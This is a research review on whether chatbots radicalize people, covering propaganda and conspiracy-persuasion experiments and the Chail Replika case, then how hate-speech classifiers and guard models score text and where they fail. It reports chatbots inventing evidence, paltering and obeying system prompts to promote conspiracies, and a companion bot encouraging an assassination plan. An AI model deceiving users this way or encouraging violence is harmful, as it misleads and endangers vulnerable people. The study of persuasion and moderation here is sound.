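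The European Commission's *LLMs Promote Radicalization via Engagement with Extremist Content and Communities* (2026) tests what two language models wrote about an online community, not what readers then believed. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) describes a theoretical model with four phases: exposure, reinforcement, joining a group and, rarely, violence. It proposes ways that AI could speed up this process but does not measure whether it does.

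Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, ran an experiment on simulated people. They gave a language model 3,309 personas based on answers to an American survey, and had a second model try to make each persona's beliefs more extreme. Reinforcing a belief the persona already held worked better than promoting one it considered unimportant. It would be risky to apply this to humans. One measure of radicalization was willingness to go to war, even for beliefs such as "Retirement enhances quality of life", and a model that becomes more willing to fight over such a belief is probably a poor guide to how people behave.

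### Propaganda written by a machine

Propaganda articles written by a language model seem to persuade people about as well as those written by humans. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia had probably backed, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three articles on each topic. Respondents said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

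Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article. After a person removed the two GPT-3 articles (of 18) that missed the point, agreement among GPT-3 readers rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

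The comparison between human and machine is more informative than the size of the increase. Many respondents had probably never heard these claims, so an article that reported one as fact could easily persuade them for a few minutes. The claims were also about foreign policy, and people may change their minds about that more readily than about whether they hate their neighbours.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in a real campaign. It studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia that began rewriting articles with an OpenAI model in September 2023. The site then published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change, and its articles remained about as persuasive.

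AI-generated extremist propaganda can fool experts, even though each movement has its own jargon, which might make it harder to imitate. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, 2024) tested academics who had published research on the language of ISIS or of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. The experts attributed 87% of the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS, compared with 86% of the real ones, according to *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats. Even when the researchers warned them that some texts were synthetic, they did only slightly better than guessing.

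The system used in that survey also produced a lot of unusable text, and most of the rest needed small corrections from someone who knew the jargon. This is probably less of an obstacle now because newer models write much better. The survey measured whether experts could identify fake text, but not whether the text persuaded anyone. If readers cannot tell synthetic propaganda from human propaganda, both should affect them about equally, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

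### Four experiments on conspiracy theories

A conversation could have more influence than an article. The closest causal evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75.

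Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In every experiment except the third, they also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and in the first three experiments the typical conversation lasted less than six minutes. Participants then rated the theory again.

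In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against (10.1 to 14.1). The two changes did not differ significantly in size, so on average the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

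The standardised rise was g = 1.19, compared with 0.08 for a single exposure to radicalizing media. The researchers had excluded everyone with a firm opinion, so the standard deviation of the starting scores was only about 11 points, and dividing the rise by such a small number makes g large. Undecided people may also be easier to persuade than the general public.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a theory that the chatbot had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. An immediate correction therefore works, at least when people also learn that they were deceived, but ordinary users may never receive one. Because every misled participant received a correction, the experiments cannot show how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

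The later experiments varied the model and its instructions. The table shows the average change in belief and how often an automated fact-checker rated the chatbot's claims in support of the theory as false.

| Chatbot | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
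| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference to the rise in belief, but an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut it by about two-thirds. In roughly 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the chatbot did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was also less persuasive.

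Belief still rose by 4.55 points, which Costello and colleagues attribute to paltering, or using true statements to mislead. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch a chatbot that picks suggestive facts and leaves out their context, just as it would not catch a hateful writer who lists only genuine crimes committed by immigrants.

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which tried to promote the theories in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against them in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14 points, even though the researchers had told the model to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time, although Claude had the lowest risk score when Dukić and colleagues posed as hateful users. In the fourth experiment, the request came from the system prompt rather than the user, so a model that resists a hateful user may still follow an operator's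 instructions to mislead people.

In the same experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. After they heard arguments for it, the share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. It did not change reliably with Gemini. Arguments for a theory apparently made people believe it more without making them much more willing to support it publicly.

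Some of this probably applies to hate and extremism, because many extremist beliefs are conspiracy theories, including the centuries-old claim that Jews control finance. A chatbot that can persuade undecided people that the September 11 attacks were an inside job could probably persuade some of them of that claim too. A chatbot's instructions probably matter as much when the theory is hateful, and at least one operator, Gab, already runs a chatbot that promotes hateful theories.

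Hostility toward a group and support for violence are different parts of the problem, and these experiments measured neither. The belief that a secret group runs the banks is a claim about facts, whereas support for attacking its supposed members is a moral judgement. The experiments also left out firm believers, who may be more likely to act. Participants were 59 years old on average in the first two experiments and in their late forties in the others, while much of the concern about radicalization focuses on teenagers and young men.

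### Support for violence after an assassination

In a second set of experiments, researchers did ask participants about violence. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Of these, 1,042 held conspiratorial views about the killing. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to talk with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of such views, a quarter to read a list of 15 facts about the killing, and a quarter to debate with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

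The conversation about the killing reduced participants' belief in their own theories by 7.5 points compared with the debate about pets, and by 6.5 points compared with the list. It did so even though the chatbot wrongly claimed in 34 conversations across the full study that nobody had murdered Kirk.

Participants also answered four questions about political violence, including whether it was justified for their party's supporters to use violence for political goals or to send threats to the other party's leaders. On a scale from 0 to 100, support averaged 12.1 after the conversation about the killing, 12.0 after the debate about pets and 9.9 after the list of facts. None of the differences was statistically significant.

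A chatbot conversation that weakened belief in conspiracy theories about a political killing did not detectably change support for political violence. That support was already near the bottom of the scale, so it could not fall much. Because the chatbot argued against the theories, the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot that promoted them would increase support for violence. The result does suggest that researchers should not use a change in conspiracy belief as a stand-in for a change in support for violence.

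Low average support is a general problem for this kind of research. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) measured changes in people's political intolerance and support for democratic norms after they argued about politics with a chatbot. The researchers expected scores to bunch at the ends of the scales, making changes hard to measure. A direct test of radicalization would need either a very large sample or people who already sympathise with a violent cause. Recruiting sympathisers would raise the same ethical problem as showing people real propaganda.

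### Reinforcement, validation and trust

Researchers have suggested that chatbots might be unusually influential because they reinforce a person's views in private, because they validate feelings, or because people trust machines. The experiments give partial evidence on each explanation.

The results on social media posts fit the idea that privacy matters. Participants may have hesitated to post a theory because other people could object. Friends also can't challenge a new belief that a person keeps private. But private reinforcement is supposed to build up over weeks, and these conversations lasted a few minutes.

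On emotional validation, Seckin and colleagues cite research suggesting that sycophancy can make people's attitudes more extreme. But in larger experiments on persuasion, facts, or apparent facts, seemed to be the main influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight rhetorical strategies by measuring people's political attitudes just before and after they heard from a model. Almost 77,000 people in the UK took part, according to the London School of Economics news item *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. Arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded them most, but also tended to be less accurate.

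Validation could still matter by keeping people talking to the chatbot. A lonely man who feels that a chatbot understands him may return every evening and hear far more arguments than a survey participant does. An experiment that consists of one short conversation with a stranger cannot test this.

When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments on conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose slightly more among people the chatbot had misled than among those whose beliefs it had tried to correct. The misleading chatbot may have seemed more agreeable because it supported a theory those people already found plausible.

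But trust in machines cannot be the whole explanation, because earlier research cited by Costello and colleagues found that debunking by AI also works when participants think they are talking to a human expert. Users may also be able to guard against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before a chatbot tried to change their minds, offered some protection.

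All these experiments also recruit their participants, whereas in everyday life people have to choose to talk with a chatbot and keep doing so. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, notes that a recruiter who relied on an extremist chatbot would need users to find it themselves. Such users may already be interested in the cause, so a survey of them would have the same selection problem as surveys of people who watch extremist videos. Reach also limits chatbots in ordinary political persuasion. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes research that found traditional campaign methods currently scale better than chatbots.

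### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had confided in a chatbot on the companion app Replika. This is the best-documented case of its kind because *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the evidence.

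Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre in India. That spring, he applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2, so the chatbot cannot have given him the idea. The "long relationship" described in some accounts lasted just over three weeks.

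Chail's chatbot, which he called Sarai, both encouraged and discouraged him. On December 11, when Chail said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On December 17, he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. According to the prosecution's account in The Journal (2023), the chatbot replied "that's very wise" and told him it thought he could do it. On December 22, it reassured him that he could go ahead earlier than planned. On December 24, it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

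Two psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis, but both thought the chatbot might have influenced him. One, who was treating him, believed he had been psychotic and that his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The other, the prosecution's expert, did not think he was psychotic but said the chatbot's support may have strengthened his intentions. The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. He also found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, and sentenced him to nine years.

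Chail told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered the same chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, so he decided to give himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

Chail's case shows that a commercial companion app can encourage a man who has told it that he plans a murder. The dates show that the app did not turn a peaceful teenager into an assassin. But nobody can know whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without it, and he already had the weapon when he first used the app. This one case cannot show how often chatbots have such influence, because courts hear only about people who act. If a chatbot talks someone out of an attack at home, there is no trial and probably no record.

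In December 2025, Allen described Chail's as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalize himself toward political violence, but noted a possible second case in the French courts. Another alleged case has since emerged. According to The New Republic's *AI chatbots supercharging digital radicalization*, the family of a man named Gavalas has sued Google, alleging that Gemini convinced him he was at the centre of a vast political conspiracy and directed him to carry out an attack. This is so far only the family's account, but if proved, it would go further than the Chail case because the chatbot would have supplied the plan.

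### Conversations that reduce hostility

Chatbots can also make people less hostile. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. In most of them, participants talked with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party.

People were more willing to have this conversation with a machine than with a human. Participants chose between talking with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a set time. On average, they would accept 9.65 minutes of thinking about death to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid an artificial one.

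In another experiment, Democrats spent ten minutes asking a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 among those who had chatted about cats and dogs (d = 0.58). The effect extended to behaviour in a sample from both parties, where 67% of those who had discussed immigration with an artificial opponent then chose to talk with a real one, compared with 61% of those who had talked about pets.

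The chatbot's friendliness does not seem to explain the change. In the ten-minute experiment, an automated rater scored the chatbot that discussed pets as slightly more empathetic than the "Republican" one. The political chatbots were most distinctive in contradicting stereotypes. Democrats had greatly underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment, and even a chatbot that exaggerated Republican views was closer to the truth than their estimates. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) likewise reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarization when it took positions people did not expect from its party.

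These results concern ordinary party politics. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not measure support for anti-democratic action, and disliking Republicans is very different from wanting to attack them. An extremist might also avoid a chatbot that plays the enemy, or dismiss its moderate answers as lies.

The improvement also mostly faded within a week. In the last experiment, a five-minute conversation raised Democrats' warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 points, but a week later the average difference was about one point and no longer statistically significant. A rank-based analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. If hostility fades as quickly, a single bad answer should matter much less than reading such answers regularly, but nobody has tested this with a chatbot that stirs up hostility.

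## How content classifiers reach a decision

Companies that run chatbots try to filter out hateful and dangerous text, usually with a content classifier, even though the text's effect on readers is uncertain. Classifiers differ mainly in whether their rule comes from a list of words, a set of labelled examples, or a written policy.

### From a message to an action

Suppose a user types, "Write a leaflet telling our street why the Roma family at number 9 should leave." The operator can have a classifier check this message before the chatbot answers, check the answer afterwards, or both. A classifier that checks the answer usually receives the user's message as well, because an answer such as "Yes, you should do it tonight" could be harmless or could encourage violence, depending on what the user asked.

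The classifier then scores each harm category. OpenAI's current developer guide describes a free moderation model with 13 categories, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives the leaflet request 0.82 for hate, 0.55 for harassment and 0.02 for violence. If an operator blocks requests that score above 0.9 for hate and sends those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, this request would go to the reviewer. If the operator lowered the blocking threshold to 0.8, the request would be blocked before it reached the chatbot.

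OpenAI's model also returns a yes or no for each category, but the company advises developers to treat the scores as signals and not to block content automatically because of them. For instance, the model can flag a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful request. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so developers may have to reset their thresholds.

### Word lists and trained scorers

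The simplest classifier is a word list. A program flags any text that contains a word on the list, so anyone can see why it flagged a message. The leaflet request contains no slur, so it would pass. Adding "Roma" to the list would catch the request, but it would also flag every question about Roma music.

Platforms use a related method for extremist material they have seen before. They reduce each item to a short code called a hash and look for the same code in a shared database. In early 2024, the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism held more than 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 images, videos and texts, according to Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*. Hashes are much less useful against a chatbot, because it usually writes text that isn't in any database.

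A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label thousands of texts as harmful or harmless, and developers adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels. It can learn that "should leave" suggests harm near the name of an ethnic group, even though none of the words is offensive. But the written policy is never part of its input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. The classifier has to infer the rule from the examples, so a company that changes its policy needs new labels and more training.

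The best-known trained scorer is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. A vendor directory's entry, *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, lists toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity among the things it scores. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close after December 31, 2026, because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. The closure will make it hard to repeat studies that used Perspective's scores, such as the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. Users can download and run Detoxify, a scorer from 2020, themselves, so it doesn't depend on a company keeping a service open.

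In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) name OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among the tools that developers now present as successors to Perspective. All four are built from language models.

### Guard models with a fixed list

Llama Guard, made by Meta, is a language model trained to classify messages instead of answering them. Software puts the user's message, and the chatbot's reply if there is one, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. Thirteen come from the 2024 MLCommons list of hazards, and the other covers the abuse of tools that run computer code. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated. For the leaflet request, the right answer would be "unsafe" and S10, the code for hate.

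OpenAI's moderation model also has fixed categories but returns scores. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024) and withdrew its older text-only models in October 2025. WildGuard, from Ai2, indicates whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, but not which category applies.

Both OpenAI's model and Llama Guard were still available in the second half of 2026. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* offers Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter version that handles text and images.

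Guard models can use what their underlying language model has learned about the world, such as who the Roma are and what people say about them. But an operator who disagrees with the category definitions can do little except move a threshold, ignore a category or retrain the model.

### Guard models that read a written policy

With other guard models, the operator supplies the rule along with the message. Google's ShieldGemma receives a message, a short policy and a question asking whether the message violates it. Its standard hate policy covers slurs, calls for violence and dehumanising language, and it allows positive references to a protected group. An operator could add a sentence about campaigns to drive a family out of a neighbourhood, and the new rule would apply to the next message.

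Google's model card, *ShieldGemma*, describes the model as "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the safety principles, so their wording may heavily affect the result. Google still offers this text version in three sizes. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes the newer model as an image classifier, so that model does not replace the original.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 with weights that anyone can download. The model takes a text and a policy of any kind, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. For example, a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating. The reasoning helps a developer see how the model may have misread a rule, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

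OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading a policy and reasoning about it also takes longer, so OpenAI often uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts its own reasoning model should examine.

### Turning Yes and No into a score

A language model chooses its next word by giving every possible word a score. ShieldGemma uses this to produce a number instead of a bare verdict. After the question about the policy, the software looks at the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", written s_yes and s_no, and calculates

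p = exp(s_yes) / (exp(s_yes) + exp(s_no))

exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. This makes both quantities positive, and dividing by their sum puts p between 0 and 1. Suppose the leaflet request gets a score of 2 for Yes and 1 for No. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so p = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, which Chance and Chang used for ShieldGemma, the system would flag the request.

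Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 for Yes gives 0.95.

The full formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024) has two extra settings. The first, temperature, divides both scores before the calculation, and a temperature above 1 moves p toward 0.5. The second adds a constant to the top of the fraction and twice that constant to the bottom, which also moves p toward 0.5. Google's published tests used a temperature of 1 and a constant of 0, which gives the simple formula.

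A p of 0.73 means that the model gives Yes about 2.7 times the probability of No. The share of messages with this score that are harmful can differ from 73%, so to measure it an operator has to collect messages that scored about 0.73 and have people judge them.

### Where the training labels come from

Google's team generated most of ShieldGemma's training examples by asking another language model for harmful and harmless messages on many topics. One request for hate speech produced a message asking for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group, so the team could not simply label each text with the harm it had requested.

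The team therefore used human raters. It selected 15,000 of about 134,000 examples, favouring those that were hard for an existing model to classify. Three raters judged each example, and the majority verdict became the label. The team trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 of these examples and kept 4,500 for testing. It also made extra training examples by swapping identity terms, such as one nationality for another, and keeping the label. This teaches the model to treat an insult the same way whichever group it targets.

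OpenAI's training data combines real messages, stripped of identifying details, with expert labels and synthetic text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one set of synthetic sentences built on templates such as "[subject] is selfish". This sentence is hateful when the subject is "Latino" and harmless when it is "black blanket". Adding 69,000 such examples to an earlier model's training data raised its average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

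A majority vote hides disagreement, because a text that two of three raters call hateful gets the same label as one that all three do. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a certain joke hateful. Three raters chosen at random would label it hateful about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648) and harmless the other 35%. Either way, the classifier learns from the label as if it were certain.

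Some researchers discard disputed texts instead. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three language models label messages about finance, medicine and law, and kept a message only if at least two models chose the same category. This removed 4.8% of the messages. The rule could remove a message that all three models considered harmful, if one called it violence, another harassment and the third hate speech. Discarding disputed messages gives cleaner labels, but a classifier in use still has to label messages like these.

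People also disagree often enough to affect test results. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked five annotators to judge 200 texts. On average, two annotators agreed 70% of the time on whether the wording was offensive, 71% on whether the writer had harmful intent and 83% on whether the text gave practical help with something harmful. The researchers chose many difficult texts, so agreement on ordinary messages would probably be higher. Even so, if a classifier matched one group of annotators perfectly, another group would consider some of its decisions wrong.

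### Why most flags can be wrong

How many flags are correct depends on prevalence, the share of all messages that are harmful, as well as on the classifier. Call the prevalence q, the recall R and the false positive rate F. The classifier correctly flags a share q × R of all messages and wrongly flags a share (1 − q) × F. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = qR / (qR + (1 − q)F)

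If a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 900 of the harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, the number of wrong flags drops to 999, and 900 of 1,899 flags are right, or about 47%. For nine flags in ten to be right, the classifier could flag only 100 harmless messages, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Improving recall would help far less. With perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate, still only about 9% of flags would be right.

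The table shows precision at 90% recall for several levels of prevalence.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision at 1% false positive rate | Precision at 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 24% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 69% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last two rows match test sets that researchers use. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares classifiers on four hate speech datasets, in which between 24% and 69% of the texts are hateful. A classifier could have a precision of 97% on such a test and 8% on a service where one message in a thousand is harmful. An operator therefore needs to know the false positive rate on its own traffic, which it can't learn from a published precision figure.

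### Accuracy in 2026

Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high. For macro-F1, they calculate F1 separately for hateful and harmless texts and average the two, so a classifier can't score well just by always choosing the more common label.

The table shows macro-F1 for some of the models that Paschalides and colleagues tested in 2026. On each dataset, the models received that dataset's definition of hate speech. The Dynamic dataset contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab. HateCheck consists of short test cases, such as threats, negated insults and replies that criticise hate speech.

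| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| CoPE | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.936 |
| Decider | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna are general-purpose OpenAI models. CoPE is a small model trained to apply written policies. Jev and Decider are structured decision models, a newer type that chooses from a fixed set of answers.

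No model was best on every dataset. Surprisingly, both GPT models did better on texts written to fool classifiers than on real posts, possibly because short, carefully written test cases have clearer right answers than YouTube comments. HateXplain's creators never published their exact definition, so Paschalides and colleagues had to substitute a related one.

Models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. On HateXplain, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Given the dataset's make-up, this implies that it flagged about 44% of the non-hateful posts. Sol caught fewer hateful posts (78%) but had a precision of 64%. These false positive rates would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but most everyday messages should be easier to classify than HateXplain's non-hateful posts, many of which are offensive in other ways.

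The same study shows that trained scorers transfer poorly to new material. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one dataset at a time, and it scored 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from the same dataset. After training on MHS, it scored only 0.273 on HateCheck. The datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so the drop has no single cause. A company that buys a scorer trained on another platform's posts could face all these differences.

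Guard models vary just as much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), from the makers of a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.71 on harmful requests in the Aegis 2.0 dataset and 0.63 on harmful replies. It scored 0.26 on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. Llama Guard 3, which is older and smaller, did slightly better on all three (0.76, 0.64 and 0.30).

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.80 on ToxicChat for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. OpenAI wrote a short policy for that test, whereas Llama Guard uses its own hazard list, which may omit much of what ToxicChat's annotators called toxic. Part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.80 may therefore reflect a mismatch between definitions rather than an inability to recognise the content. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) shows that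 the performance of OpenAI's model also varied, with F1 scores from 0.715 to 0.908 on several tests of chatbot replies.

Larger models are not reliably better. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did substantially worse than several smaller guard models, although it had beaten its rivals in Google's own tests two years earlier. GLiGuard has only 0.3 billion parameters and came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on harmful requests, but its developers ran this comparison.

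OpenAI reports that its moderation model has an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate, 0.711 for hateful threats, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.875 for violence. The company published these figures in June 2026 but measured them when it released the model in September 2024.

### When the policy changes

A guard model that reads a policy is attractive mainly because an operator can change the rule without retraining the model. Sometimes this clearly improves detection. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on harmful requests to AI agents that do professional work, a type of content that general safety lists cover poorly. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list, detected 10.9% of the harmful requests. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5%, and so still missed about half.

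OpenAI's own test was stricter. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. A fairly good classifier can score low on this measure. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used.

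Paschalides and colleagues compared the answers of the structured decision models and CoPE, but not the GPT models, with and without the dataset's definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a decision model's answers. Across 28 comparisons, it significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 and worsened it in 8, with no clear change in the other 12. In one case, it corrected 7% of the answers and made 14% wrong. CoPE, which was trained to follow policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

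Some of a classifier's apparent errors may come from the labels it is compared with. Annotators do not always follow the definition they are given, so a model that applies it faithfully can disagree with them. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by creating separate labels for three narrower rules. The appearance rule covers offensive wording, the intention rule covers writers who favour harm, and the demonstration rule covers text with usable instructions or detail. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For example, a text broke the intention rule if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval of harm, and its approval score exceeded its neutral reporting score by more than 2. In a sample of 200 texts, these labels matched the majority of human annotators 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention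 and 98% for demonstration.

The researchers then tested four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them one rule at a time. On a set of online comments, Gemini had caught 92% of the harmful texts under the original labels, which combine many kinds of harm. When given only the intention rule, it caught just 25% of the texts that broke it.

Much of the difficulty was in distinguishing harmful intent from practical help. The message "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule. Llama 3.1 classified it as breaking both. For ToxicChat messages that broke only one of these two rules, GPT-5.2 applied both rules correctly 17% of the time, Gemini 7% and Llama 6%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they tended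 to give the same answer whichever rule they received.

Newer models may do better, and the labels depend on GPT-4.1's scores and the researchers' formulas. But an operator may well want to treat these cases differently, for example by blocking a guide to poisoning while offering support to someone who writes angrily about a former partner. A classifier that labels both "harmful" cannot separate them, however well it scores on a combined test.

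Chance and Chang found a similar problem with general-purpose models that judged how people were using slurs. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the reasons the models gave more than the decisions they made. A plausible explanation that cites the new policy is therefore weak evidence that the model has followed it. For a more direct check, Paschalides and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on a sample of messages that people have labelled under the operator's own policy.

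## What classifiers miss and what they wrongly flag

A classifier can score well overall and still get one kind of text wrong nearly every time. It may flag harmless text that contains a word common in abuse, or miss hateful text that contains no such word. To find these failures, researchers write test sentences that each isolate one feature.

### HateCheck and paired sentences

Suppose a classifier flags "Norwegians are rude", a mild attack on a nationality. A tester then tries "It's unfair to say Norwegians are rude", which repeats the insult to reject it. If the classifier flags this too, it has learned to react to a nationality next to an insult, but not to recognize when the writer disagrees with the insult. A mistake on a real post is harder to interpret because the post might contain a slur, a joke and a quotation, any of which could have caused the mistake.

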